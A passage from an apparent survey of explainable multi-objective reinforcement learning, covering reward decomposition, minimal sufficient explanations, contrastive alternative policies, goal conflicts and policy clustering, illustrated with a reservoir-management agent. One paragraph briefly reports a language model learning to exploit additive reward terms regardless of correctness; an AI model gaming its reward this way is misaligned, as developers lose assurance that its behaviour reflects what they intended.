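The most direct test would be to give people the same kind of explanation for agents with, say, three, six and twelve objectives, and measure how well they understand each agent. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with multi-objective reinforcement learning agents. Some newer studies with people use fewer objectives than the early ones. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), for example, participants chose magazine cover photos by balancing two objectives, realism and vivid colours.

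*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) describes the closest experiment, which varied the number of features in a reward function, the formula that determines an agent's rewards, often as a weighted sum of features. More features were associated with a higher workload and a poorer understanding of the reward. Telling people about the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving them all or nearly all of the information increased their workload. In the complex cases, explanations that combined features into broader concepts were associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants. This is good evidence that adding objectives makes explanations harder to follow, but knowing what an agent's rewards are is only part of understanding a trade-off between the long-term results of two actions.

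Even experts can struggle to use a reward function that they can read in full. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) studied reinforcement learning practitioners. When they saw only the reward functions, 55 per cent did no better than chance at choosing ones that would improve an agent's policy. Most did better when they also saw a score for how well each function was aligned, though three people chose perfectly without it.

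Shorter explanations take less effort to follow but can leave out too much. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) showed people coloured maps of a grid in which every square had its own reward. The maps divided the grid into between one and eight regions. Some grouped squares with similar rewards, while others used regions that had little to do with the rewards, such as vertical strips. This let the researchers vary a map's detail separately from its accuracy.

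In a grid with random rewards, more detailed maps were associated with a higher workload (a correlation of 0.53), and less accurate maps with a poorer understanding of which features mattered most (−0.83). In a grid where rewards changed smoothly from square to square, the link between detail and workload was weaker and not significant (0.23, p = .13), but the link between inaccuracy and understanding was even stronger (−0.97). A map with few regions was therefore useful only if it grouped similar squares together. The regions contained squares rather than objectives, but a summary that merges the reservoir's twelve rows into three or four could also go wrong by grouping rows that aren't alike.

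Another way to shorten an explanation is to direct people's attention to the parts that matter. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people taught a robot by guiding its arm through tasks with four relevant features. When the robot's explanation named the features to focus on, and the learning method assumed that people had focused on them, the robot recovered the intended reward more accurately. Participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly between conditions (F(2,22) = 0.76, p = .480), perhaps because moving the arm took the same physical effort each time.

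## Is it enough to name the objectives that decided the choice?

The explanation of the reservoir agent's decision would be much shorter if it named only the decisive objectives. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposed a precise rule for picking them. The rule needs an accurate value for each objective, which some learning methods don't provide.

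### One action value per objective

With reward decomposition, the action value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s is the sum of a separate value Q_c(s, a) for each objective c:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q_d(s, a)

With unequal weights, this becomes a weighted sum. Splitting the reward this way loses nothing, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. This holds only if all the values refer to the same future behaviour.

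The reward difference explanation, or RDX, compares two actions a and b on each objective:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b)

The reservoir table is an RDX for releasing water instead of holding it. Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that an RDX can overwhelm people when there are many objectives. They mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward had more than ten parts.

### Learning values that describe the agent

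After each action, the agent receives a reward r_c for each objective and reaches a new state s′. It then moves Q_c(s, a) a little towards a target:

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

The second term stands for all later rewards, so it matters which next action a′ the learning method assumes. Two methods differ only in this choice:

- **Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ)** uses the action with the highest total over all objectives, so a′ is the same for every objective.
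- **Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA)** uses the action with the highest Q_c, so each objective has its own a′.

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues designed HRA to speed up learning and used it to beat human scores at Ms. Pac-Man (*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Each of its values describes a future in which every later action serves only one objective. An agent with twelve objectives can't follow twelve such futures at once, so the values don't describe what it will do. Van Seijen and colleagues note that the summed values differ from the true optimal ones.

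*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of the harm this can do, adapted here to the reservoir. Suppose the agent has one block of water. It can send it to the city for a reward of 10 on city water, send it to the farms for a reward of 10 on irrigation, or wait a day. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 9 on city water under HRA, because the city could have the water tomorrow, and 9 on irrigation, because the farms could. The total of 18 exceeds the 10 for using the water now, so the agent waits every day and earns nothing. Its RDX for waiting instead of supplying the city would show a gain of 9 for irrigation, although the farms never receive any water. With drQ, waiting is worth 9 on one objective and nothing on the other, so the agent uses the water today.

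Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the same failure in Cliffworld, a small grid with separate rewards for gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. Reaching a treasure, a cliff or the monster ends the episode. In the cell directly below a treasure, the HRA agent should have moved up, but it kept moving right into a wall until the episode ran out. The separate values showed why. For each of the three moves that did not end the episode, HRA predicted that the agent would get the treasure plus some gold it could still collect, whereas moving up would give only the treasure. The agent collected neither because it stayed by the wall.

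The grid was small enough for the researchers to calculate the true values of each agent's current policy. By the end of training, the drQ values were almost exactly right, but the HRA values were still far off.

They also proved that drQ learns the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning steps shrink at a suitable rate. Each Q_c then converges, with probability one, to the reward for objective c that the best overall policy collects. The usual proof for single-objective learning shows that the totals converge. Convergence is harder to prove for the separate values, because each one depends on a next action that all the others help to choose. But after finitely many updates, every further update shrinks the error. Intuitively, the best actions have stopped changing by then, so each value only has to converge for a fixed policy. The theorem covers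 agents that store a number for every state and action, but not neural networks.

Septon and colleagues nevertheless used HRA for the reward bars in their highway and Pacman experiments. They checked that the highway agent learned about as well as one with a single reward, but a good score doesn't guarantee that the bars show the rewards the agent itself can expect. Another method, drSARSA, learns from the next action the agent actually takes during training, so its values still include accidents caused by random trial actions. The reward bars revealed this same flaw in the strategy game.

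### The smallest set of gains that is enough

Once the agent has an RDX, the minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, selects from it in two halves. Let L be the total size of all the losses. The positive half, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of objectives whose gains add up to more than L:

sum of Δ_c over MSX⁺ > L

A program can find it greedily, by adding gains from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds L. If several sets of the same size have sums above L, the program chooses the one with the largest sum.

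The negative half, MSX⁻, shows why none of those gains is superfluous. Let v be the sum of the gains in MSX⁺ without the smallest one. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of losses whose total size is more than v:

sum of |Δ_c| over MSX⁻ > v

These losses would outweigh the positive half if any one of its gains were missing. The same greedy procedure finds them, starting from the largest loss.

In the reservoir example, the losses total 16. The table shows both searches.

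| Gain added | Running total | Loss added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town flooding (6) | 6 | City water (5) | 5 |
| Power this month (5) | 11 | Power next season (4) | 9 |
| Dam safety (4) | 15 | Irrigation (3) | 12 |
| Farmland flooding (3) | 18 | Water temperature (2) | 14 |
| | | Industry (1) | 15 |
| | | Grid stability (1) | 16 |
| **Must exceed** | **16** | **Must exceed** | **15** |

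Three gains total only 15, so the positive half needs a fourth, which raises the total to 18. Without the smallest of the four, the total would fall back to 15, and the losses exceed 15 only when all six are included. The "minimal" explanation therefore keeps ten of the twelve objectives, leaving out only fish migration and the wetland.

### When the explanation is short

Now suppose a severe storm is coming and the gain for town flooding is +20 instead of +6, with everything else unchanged. This gain alone outweighs all the losses, so it is the only one in the positive half. Removing it would leave that half empty, so v is 0 and a single loss is enough for the negative half. The rule is to use the largest loss, which is city water. The explanation now includes only two objectives. Releasing the water protects the town, which outweighs everything lost, and the biggest loss is to the city's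 water supply.

The definitions also limit how much an MSX can leave out. The omitted gains must total less than the margin of the decision, which was 5 in the original example. Fish migration and the wetland total 3, so both could be omitted, but also omitting farmland flooding would have brought the total to 6. The omitted losses must total less than L − v, which was 16 − 15 = 1, and no loss was that small, so none could be omitted. An MSX is therefore short when one or two large gains outweigh all the losses, and long when the decision is close or depends on many gains of similar size. People probably ask most often about close decisions.

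Results from an earlier version of the idea fit this pattern. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) explained the advice of planning programs, including one that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. Explanations for the handwashing program drew on 19 possible terms, each giving the expected number of times a situation with a particular reward would occur. Across 382 randomly generated starting states, explanations needed between two and six terms. The second-best action was worth on average 51 per cent as much as the best one where two terms were enough, and 69 per cent where six were needed.

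However, the 19 terms came from only three reward variables, so the program did not have 19 competing objectives. Its selection rule also differed from that of an MSX. It counted every omitted term at its worst possible value, and the selected terms had to justify the action against all alternatives at once, without listing any losses. An MSX uses the losses the agent predicts and compares only two actions, so a user who wonders about five alternatives needs five explanations.

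Juozapaitis and colleagues applied the MSX to Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with eight reward types. Four were shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, for instance by rewarding the craft for getting closer to the landing pad. In a typical state near the pad, the reasons for firing the main engine came mainly from two shaping rewards, for speed and distance. The crash penalty hardly mattered, although avoiding a crash was one of the real goals. This surprised the researchers, and a designer looking only at the total value could easily have missed it.

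The largest agents with this kind of explanation appear in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020). These agents predict meaningful features of the future, such as damage to a base, and calculate action values from them. In the strategy game Tug of War, one agent used 17 features and another used 131. The researchers computed only the positive half of the MSX, which was always very small in their Lunar Lander examples. For instance, a better chance of landing safely was enough to explain why the agent preferred the main engine to the left one. These are selected examples, and the researchers left tests with users to future work.

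### Several sets can be enough

The reservoir's positive half could have included fish migration instead of farmland flooding. Fish migration and the three largest gains total 17, which is also more than 16. The rule selects farmland flooding because it gives a larger total, 18. A reader who sees only the chosen set may wrongly conclude that fish migration was too unimportant to affect the decision.

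Another set of five gains leaves out dam safety: town flooding, this month's power, farmland flooding, fish migration and the wetland. They total 17, and removing any one leaves 16 or less, so there are three sets from which nothing can be removed. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, argue that questions of this kind usually call for several minimal sets, although standard learning methods may find only one. They train a program to propose sets and reward each proposal for what it adds to the combined coverage of all the successful ones. In their experiments, the program found most of the minimal sets. Applying the method to an agent's objectives would be new.

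Town flooding and this month's power appear in all three reservoir sets. Each has a gain at least as large as the margin of 5, so removing either one would mean the release was no longer better than holding the water. Naming just these two objectives gives a short and true explanation of what was necessary for the decision, but they were not sufficient, because their gains total 11 and the losses total 16.

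*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar test for actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to push a joint. Its influence measure estimates how far the agent's action would shift if one objective were removed from the sum. An objective with a large value can have little influence if its value is nearly the same for every action. In one run of a simulated walking robot, forward progress usually had the most influence, but the penalty for falling had more when the robot was about to fall into a pit. Plotting influence over time makes such changes easy to see.

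Removing objectives one at a time can also mislead. If town flooding and dam safety each gained 20 units, the agent would still release the water if either one were removed, so neither would seem to matter. The MSX would include only one of the two, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

### What the sum takes for granted

An MSX compares the total gains with the total losses, so the objectives must have a common unit. The weights provide one, but people may disagree with them. If a regulator thinks the city's water should count double, the loss of 5 becomes 10 and the reservoir's total falls from +5 to 0. The original MSX correctly explains what the agent preferred, but it gives this regulator no reason to agree with the agent.

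Because the values are separate, the regulator can try out other weights without retraining the agent. But MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the values describe what to expect if the agent keeps following its present policy, not what would happen if it learned a new one for the new weights.

The method also assumes that a gain on one objective is worth the same whatever happens to the others. Lin and colleagues relaxed this assumption with a technique called integrated gradients. Suppose an option is worth its city-water score times its wetland score, and the agent prefers scores of (3, 2), worth 6, to scores of (1, 1), worth 1. The technique moves in a straight line from the worse option to the better one. Along that line, the wetland score averages 1.5, so the 2-point rise in city water receives a credit of 2 × 1.5 = 3. The city-water score averages 2, so the 1-point rise for the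 wetland receives a credit of 1 × 2 = 2. The credits add up to 5, the difference in worth between the two options, and the program can select an MSX from them as before.

The credit of 3 for city water is an average, though. The same rise would be worth 2 if the wetland stayed at 1, and 4 if it were already at 2. A list of credits doesn't show this dependence, so a user who applies the credits to another situation may draw the wrong conclusion.

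A sum can even be the wrong goal for the agent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, describes a reward that added points for correct and well-grounded answers and subtracted them for cost and redundancy. The reward was easy to reason about and improved behaviour, but each term counted whether or not the answer was correct, and the model learned to exploit this. An MSX could accurately describe such an agent's preference even if nobody intended the agent to have it.

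An MSX also doesn't show which objectives the agent needed to learn its behaviour. *TIER* (2026) trained language models to use several software tools in sequence and tested the effect of removing parts of the reward. Only the full reward kept accuracy at 90 per cent or more for sequences of every length tested. The parts worked together, so their contributions to training weren't simply additive. An objective may therefore be essential during training but missing from the explanation of a particular choice.

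### What matters to the person asking

The MSX picks the objectives that mattered most to the agent's calculation, but the reader may care about others. In the storm example, a farmer who asks why the fields are dry would hear about the town and the city but not about the irrigation loss of −3, because the agent's choice doesn't depend on it. A program could easily add any objective the user asks about, though this would make the explanation longer.

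Some of the things users care about are missing from the agent's model altogether. Khan and colleagues tested a program that recommended university courses, and asked 37 students to judge three of its explanations each. In 71 per cent of the 111 cases, the students said the explanation gave them extra information that helped them decide. In 69 per cent, they wanted further information, mostly about things the program did not consider, such as their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of the courses. They initially disagreed with 26 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds about nine. In most of the other 17 cases, the decision depended on something outside the program's model, so an explanation limited to what the model included could not have persuaded them.

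### When the values are wrong

An explanation built from learned values repeats any errors in them. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that these values are the agent's estimates, not ground truth. Their Lunar Lander agent sometimes predicted a positive value for crashing, although a crash could only bring a penalty. They forced the value to stay negative, which made it easier to interpret but did not improve the agent's landings.

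Juozapaitis and colleagues found much larger errors of this kind in their HRA lander and traced them to Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting neural networks. Adam produced small positive values early in training, and later updates amplified them. The researchers noticed the problem because they could see each value separately and knew what sign it should have.

Errors in size are harder to notice, and they can change which objectives appear. Suppose the agent overestimates the reservoir's gain for town flooding at +8 instead of +6. The three largest gains then total 17 and are enough, v falls to 13, and four losses together exceed it. The explanation shrinks from ten objectives to seven, losing farmland flooding, industry and grid stability. It looks clearer than the correct one, but the reader could not detect the mistake from it.

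### Later refinements

Researchers have since used these explanations in new areas. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies the RDX and MSX to several agents that together adjust video compression. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines reward decomposition with saliency maps and an analysis of the agent's trajectories.

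Other work helps with obtaining the objectives or discarding irrelevant ones. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to read a reward function's code and split the function into named components. *IR³* (2026) divides a learned reward for language models into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active for any one response. The breakdown is short because most features contribute nothing, whereas an MSX leaves out objectives that do contribute. *SLAC* (2025) learns which parts of a robot's action affect which reward terms and ignores the other connections. It does this to speed up learning, but the same information could shorten explanations. If two actions differ only in ways that don't affect an objective, their difference on that objective is exactly zero, so the explanation can omit it without losing information.

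Some refinements add information and so make explanations longer. An RDX doesn't show when the rewards will arrive, so *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits each objective's value by time step. For the reservoir, this could show on which days the release would put the city's water supply at risk. But with twelve objectives and thirty days, each action would have 360 numbers, and someone would have to select among those as well.

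An RDX also doesn't show what in the situation led to each value. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training a mask over the state for each objective. Each mask is trained to show what the agent needs to predict that objective's reward, to show as little else as possible, and to overlap little with the other masks. In the video game Gopher, a farmer earns points for hitting a gopher and for filling its holes. An ordinary saliency map for the hole-filling value highlighted the scoreboard, which changes as a result of the reward and doesn't cause it. The new masks highlighted the farmer and the gopher.

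To test the masks, Lu and colleagues measured how often the agent would choose the same action if it saw only the unmasked parts. It did so about 85 per cent of the time in Gopher, which has two objectives, and 66 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, which has three. Without the pressure to keep the masks small and separate, the figures were 80 per cent in Gopher and 88 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, so in Ms. Pac-Man the smaller, more separate masks were much less faithful to the agent's decisions. The researchers expect further difficulties when reward components are numerous or depend on one another. Their method also doesn't choose among objectives, so the reservoir agent would need twelve masks as well as its twelve values.

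## Can a few alternative policies make the trade-offs clear?

An agent can also explain a trade-off by describing an alternative and saying which objectives it would have improved and which it would have worsened. Researchers call this a contrastive explanation because it answers "why this and not that?" An RDX compares two actions in a single state, while other methods compare whole plans or policies.

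People seem to ask contrastive questions without prompting. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans made by a program in three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and the researchers could phrase about 90 per cent of all the questions as contrasts. In the most common type, with 75 questions, people asked why a plan included a particular action at all. To answer, the program adds the user's suggestion as a constraint, makes a new plan and compares it with the original. If the user has no alternative in mind, the program has to choose one.

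### Finding an alternative for each objective

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a way to choose alternative policies. Its example is a delivery robot that tries to save time, avoid collisions and stay out of people's private areas. The robot uses known outcome probabilities to calculate the policy with the best weighted sum, rather than learning by trial.

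The designer first ties each objective to things a person can name. Every location gets a label (public, semi-private or private), and every path has a length and a density of obstacles. The program can then express each objective's value in suitable terms. Travel time has an ordinary unit, so the robot reports 10 minutes. Collisions are events, so it reports an expected number, such as 0.8. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, and a total of penalty points would mean nothing to a user, so the robot reports that it will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

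Next, the program takes each objective in turn and looks for a policy that improves it. If more is better on every objective, as in the reservoir example, the search for objective i is:

maximise the sum of wⱼVⱼ(π) over all j ≠ i, subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π₀) + δᵢ

Here π₀ is the agent's own policy, π is the alternative, the w's are the agent's weights, and δᵢ is the smallest improvement that counts. Objective i keeps a small weight, so if two policies are otherwise equal, the search picks the one that is better on i. The resulting policy achieves the improvement with the smallest loss on the other objectives, as measured by the agent's own weights.

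A very small δᵢ may produce an alternative almost identical to the original, which would teach the user little. If δᵢ is too large, there may be no policy that reaches it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest a soft target, with a penalty for falling short of it, but they leave the choice of target and penalty open.

Finally, a template turns the comparison into a few sentences. The robot states what it could improve and by how much, shows the alternative route on a map, lists what would get worse, and says that the gain is not worth the loss. In one example, it rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. If nothing else differs, the user can infer that the robot weights one collision at least as heavily as 12.5 extra minutes. When no policy can improve an objective, the robot reports that the objective already has its best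 possible value.

### Checking a robot's route

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations with 106 online workers and excluded seven who gave invalid answers. Each participant received a price for every objective, such as one dollar per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices in each of three scenarios. The route was the best in about half of the scenarios, and in the others the robot had planned with different weights. Everyone saw the route and its values on the three objectives. The 50 people in the explanation group also saw one to three alternatives, while the 49 in the control group saw none.

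The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with explanations (95 per cent confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). For a typical participant and question, the fitted model implies that the probability of a correct answer rose from about 68 to 89 per cent when the robot's weights matched the prices, and from about 44 to 75 per cent when they did not. Confidence rose by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4 (0.43 standard deviations). A combined score, which rewarded confidence in right answers and penalised it in wrong ones, rose by 1.72 points on a scale from −4 to +4 (0.62 standard deviations).

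The task suits this kind of explanation very well. Participants could use a calculator to find the cost of the robot's route and each alternative, and an alternative with a lower cost proved that the robot's route was not the best. The control group had no alternatives to compare with the robot's route. The study is good evidence that alternatives help people check a plan against priorities they already know. It did not compare alternatives with other explanations, such as reward bars, and participants never had to work out their own priorities.

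### The same scheme for a learning agent

Zhan and Cao (2019), in *Relationship Explainable Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Explainability Generation*, applied the same scheme to an agent that learns by trial and error. The "relationship" in the title is a matrix of weights for how much each objective's value affects another's. The agent updates this matrix as it learns its policy and a separate value for each objective. To produce an explanation, it searches for alternatives one objective at a time and fills in the same kind of template.

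Zhan and Cao demonstrated the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with four objectives: moving forward, surviving, limiting control effort and limiting contact forces. Both of their sample contrasts include all four objectives. In one, changing the control reward from −5.025 to −8.236 would reduce the survival reward by 45.045 and the forward reward by 0.417, and also change the contact reward.

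A user would struggle to learn much from this. The text describes the alternative only as moving forward with "another set of actions", which is too vague to picture. The signs are also confusing, because the simulator records effort as a negative reward. A change to −8.236 therefore looks like more effort, but the agent presents it as an improvement. Zhan and Cao did not test the explanations with users, who would probably have noticed these problems.

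### Twelve alternatives with twelve changes each

When there are many objectives, showing one alternative policy per objective takes far fewer comparisons than showing one per pair of objectives. But each alternative can change the results on every objective, so the number of changes to read still grows with the square of the number of objectives.

| Objectives | Alternatives, at most | Pairs of objectives | Changes to read, at most |
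|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 6 | 6 | 15 | 36 |
| 12 | 12 | 66 | 144 |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reservoir agent looks for a policy that improves irrigation by 3 units. The best one it finds also improves next season's power by 2 and industry by 1, but it does worse on town flooding by 4, this month's power by 3, dam safety by 2, and farmland flooding and fish migration by 1 each. The agent rejects this policy because the losses total 11 and the gains only 6. A full explanation has to mention all eight objectives, yet the user learns less about the agent's priorities from it than from the robot's minutes and collisions. It shows only that the five losses together outweigh the three gains, so the user can't work out an exchange rate between any two objectives.

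The MSX rule could shorten each explanation. The losses for town flooding and this month's power add up to 7, which outweighs the total gain of 6. Without the smaller of these two losses, the gains for irrigation and next season's power would outweigh the larger one. The shorter explanation names these four objectives instead of all eight, although the user may still have to read twelve such explanations.

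Correlated objectives reduce the number of alternatives needed. If an alternative found for one objective also improves another by enough, Zhan and Cao's program skips the separate search for the second. An alternative that protects the town from floods may well protect the farmland too, so one explanation could cover both.

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) tested explanations of routes on grid maps with 100 participants. The explanations covered either every step or only the critical steps, where the choice of direction affected the route's length. Participants took less time with the shorter version but rated their understanding lower. Adding a reason to a step, such as that it led to the shortest route, raised the ratings. The study did not test what participants had actually understood.

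A small set of alternatives can also leave out the one a user would prefer. Suppose an agent with three equally weighted objectives has chosen a policy worth (10, 4, 4), and the only other policies are worth (9, 6, 0), (9, 0, 6) and (0, 8, 8). None of these improves the first objective. To improve the second by at least one unit, the search picks (9, 6, 0), because its other two values total 9 and those of (0, 8, 8) total only 8. To improve the third, it picks (9, 0, 6) for the same reason, so the user never sees (0, 8, 8).

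A user with weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) would score the agent's policy at 5.2 and both of the alternatives shown at 4.2, and might conclude that the agent had chosen well. But the same user would score the hidden policy at 6.4. The search selects alternatives using the agent's weights, so it can miss the policy that would show the user that their weights differ from the agent's.

### Goals that cannot all be met

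Any single alternative may also differ from the original in ways unrelated to the user's question. If a farmer asks the reservoir agent for a plan with full irrigation, the new plan might also produce less power, even though another plan could have met both needs. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, avoid this by describing what all possible alternatives share. Their method works with goals that a plan either meets or misses, and finds the minimal conflicts described earlier in the example of the parent's afternoon.

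In one example, a truck has 13 units of fuel and three packages to deliver. It can deliver any two, but not all three, so the three deliveries form a minimal conflict. If a user asks why the plan leaves out the first package, the answer is that delivering it would mean giving up one of the others. With 16 units of fuel, the truck can deliver all three.

To apply this to the reservoir, somebody would have to turn its objectives into goals, for instance by setting a minimum for each. Suppose there are four goals for the summer: flood protection, city water, irrigation and power. Suppose also that there are two minimal conflicts:

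- flood protection, city water and irrigation;
- irrigation and power.

The agent's plan meets every goal except irrigation. When the farmer asks why, the agent can answer that every possible plan with full irrigation would miss the power goal and also either the flood protection or the city water goal. A single alternative plan would have shown only one of these combinations.

The conflicts can also be used to find ways to resolve the problem. Fouilhé and colleagues define a minimal correction set as a group of goals whose removal makes the rest possible together, where restoring any one of the removed goals would create a conflict again. Each correction set must include at least one goal from every conflict. Here there are three options: drop irrigation alone, drop power and flood protection, or drop power and city water. A river authority may find these options easier to use than the list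 of conflicts.

The number of minimal conflicts can grow very quickly with the number of goals. No minimal conflict can contain another, so by Sperner's theorem, n goals can have at most as many minimal conflicts as there are ways to choose half of the goals, rounding down if n is odd. That maximum is 6 for four goals, 924 for twelve and 92,378 for nineteen. The parent's afternoon, with nineteen goals, had 224 minimal conflicts.

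With twelve goals, the worst case occurs when any five are possible together but no six are. All 924 conflicts can then be summarized as "You can have any five." Eifler and colleagues noticed a smaller example in a card game, where the four conflicts meant only that the player could finish any two suits. They suggested detecting such patterns automatically but left this for future work.

The largest list of conflicts in their experiments probably has a similar explanation. They tested 45 standard types of planning problem, with a budget of a quarter of the lowest known cost of meeting all the goals. The average number of conflicts was below 40 in 39 of the types, but one task, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, had 3,060, which is the number of ways to choose four balls from eighteen. The balls are interchangeable, so the whole list may mean only that the robot can move at most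 three within the budget.

Finding every conflict takes a lot of computation. A follow-up, *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020), introduced faster algorithms. With three quarters of the full budget, the earlier methods solved 522 of 1,517 test tasks and the new algorithms solved 745, leaving about half unsolved.

A learned policy can make larger tasks manageable. In *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations*, Eifler, Fišer and colleagues consider only plans that stay close to what such a policy would do. Their method never misses a real conflict entirely, but it can report false ones. In a small example with four goals, the true conflicts are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 4}. If the method follows the policy exactly, it reports that goals 1 and 4 are each impossible even on their own. If it may depart from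 the policy once, it finds {1, 2}, {1, 4} and {2, 4}, so its only mistake is to report that goals 1 and 2 conflict. A user who relied on this answer would give up a goal unnecessarily.

Minimal conflicts don't show how much of one objective a user would lose to gain more of another. They also depend on the minimum somebody sets for each goal. The agent might report that a city-water goal of 95 per cent conflicts with irrigation, but report no conflict if the goal were 94 per cent.

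People who are shown the conflicts between goals may not also need example plans. In 2026, *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations*, by Schmalz, Groß and colleagues, compared three versions of a planning tool, each used by a group of 30 people. All three versions explained the conflicts. The first used text lists and could generate example plans, the second replaced the lists with diagrams, and the third had the lists but no example plans. No version led to consistently better results over three tasks, although the first group did better than the third in one task. The tool showed which goals an example plan met but not the plan itself, so the study provides little evidence about the value of seeing a concrete alternative.

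### Showing plans the user did not ask for

Besides helping a user understand the agent's priorities, alternatives can help the agent discover what the user wants. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, argue that people's requests often rule out plans they would happily accept, because people discover which trade-offs they like only when they see real options. For example, a traveller may ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but accept 3.3 if the meals are cheap enough.

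The experiment used existing travel and shopping tasks, each paired with a simulated user who had six hidden preferences. Each request left out a trade-off that the user would accept. Language-model agents could ask the user questions or show plans, getting at most ten answers or reactions in total, and then rewrite the request. A separate program planned from the rewritten request.

In one task, a user planning a trip for two from Newark to Savannah wanted restaurants that listed at most two cuisines, and only three of the 23 restaurants qualified. But the user cared little about the number of cuisines and a lot about the price of meals. Allowing up to six cuisines when meals cost 56 dollars or less on average raised the number of permitted plans from 20 to 2,680, and the user would have accepted 81 per cent of them.

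Across 88 travel tasks, the planner found an acceptable plan 12 per cent of the time with the original request and 55 per cent with the right trade-off added. When 14 agent systems rewrote the requests, it succeeded 10 to 47 per cent of the time. About three quarters of the agents' actions were asking questions or checking plans by themselves, and only a tenth were showing plans to the user.

To test whether showing plans works better than asking about preferences, Zhang and colleagues restricted one model to a single strategy at a time. They scored each rewritten request from 0 to 100, with credit for letting in acceptable plans and keeping out unacceptable ones. Showing plans that the request excluded scored 15.0, and asking about preferences scored 5.3. The planner then found acceptable plans 35 per cent of the time with the first strategy and 22 per cent with the second.

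The comparison puts asking questions at some disadvantage. Each question could cover only one attribute, such as whether the user preferred more or fewer cuisines. The important question was whether cheaper meals would make up for more cuisines, and the strategy didn't allow it. The same model also did about as well when it could choose its own actions, leading to acceptable plans 31 to 36 per cent of the time.

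Zhang and colleagues checked the simulated users against 20 students, who each judged six scenarios on behalf of a described traveller. In each scenario, the student chose between a plan that fitted the request and one that broke it. In half of the scenarios, the plan that broke the request offered the trade-off meant to appeal to the traveller. In the rest, it offered a decoy, which compensated with something the traveller didn't care about. Students chose the plan that broke the request in 42 of the 60 cases with a real trade-off and 11 of the 60 with a decoy. Their choices matched the simulated user's 76 per cent of the time.

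This supports the trade-offs built into the tasks, but it doesn't show that the agents' conversations would help real people. The students judged on behalf of someone else, whose priorities they could read, and never talked to an agent.

Each task also contained only one hidden trade-off, between two attributes. With twelve objectives, there are 132 ways to choose one to sacrifice and another to improve. One strategy tested guesses about this pair directly, showing two plans for each guess, so its ten reactions covered five guesses. Even in these simpler tasks, it ended with a meaningful trade-off in only 28 of the 88 cases.

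## How can a large set of policies be summarised?

Showing users one alternative at a time leaves most of a Pareto front unseen. A river authority with hundreds of policies to choose from might do better to sort them into a few groups, look at one example from each, and study only the most promising group in detail. This saves work only if the policies in a group are alike in the ways that matter to the authority, and similar value vectors don't guarantee that. In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) note that two water-management policies could have similar expected returns but very different risks of disaster.

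### Grouping by results and by behaviour

Their method therefore describes each policy in two ways. One is its value vector. The other is a record of its behaviour, which consists of the five most important states the policy meets in fifty runs. HIGHLIGHTS picks these states, using the gap between the best and the worst action value as its measure of importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

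On an empty road, all actions are worth about the same, so the gap between their values is small. Just behind a slow car, one action may cause a crash and another avoid it, so the gap is large.

The program can now measure how far apart two policies are in their results and, separately, in their behaviour. It judges a grouping with a standard measure called the silhouette. If a is a policy's average distance to the others in its group, and b is its average distance to the policies in the nearest other group, then the policy's silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. With a = 1 and b = 4, for example, it is 0.75. The average over all policies lies between −1 and 1, and a high value means the groups are compact and far apart.

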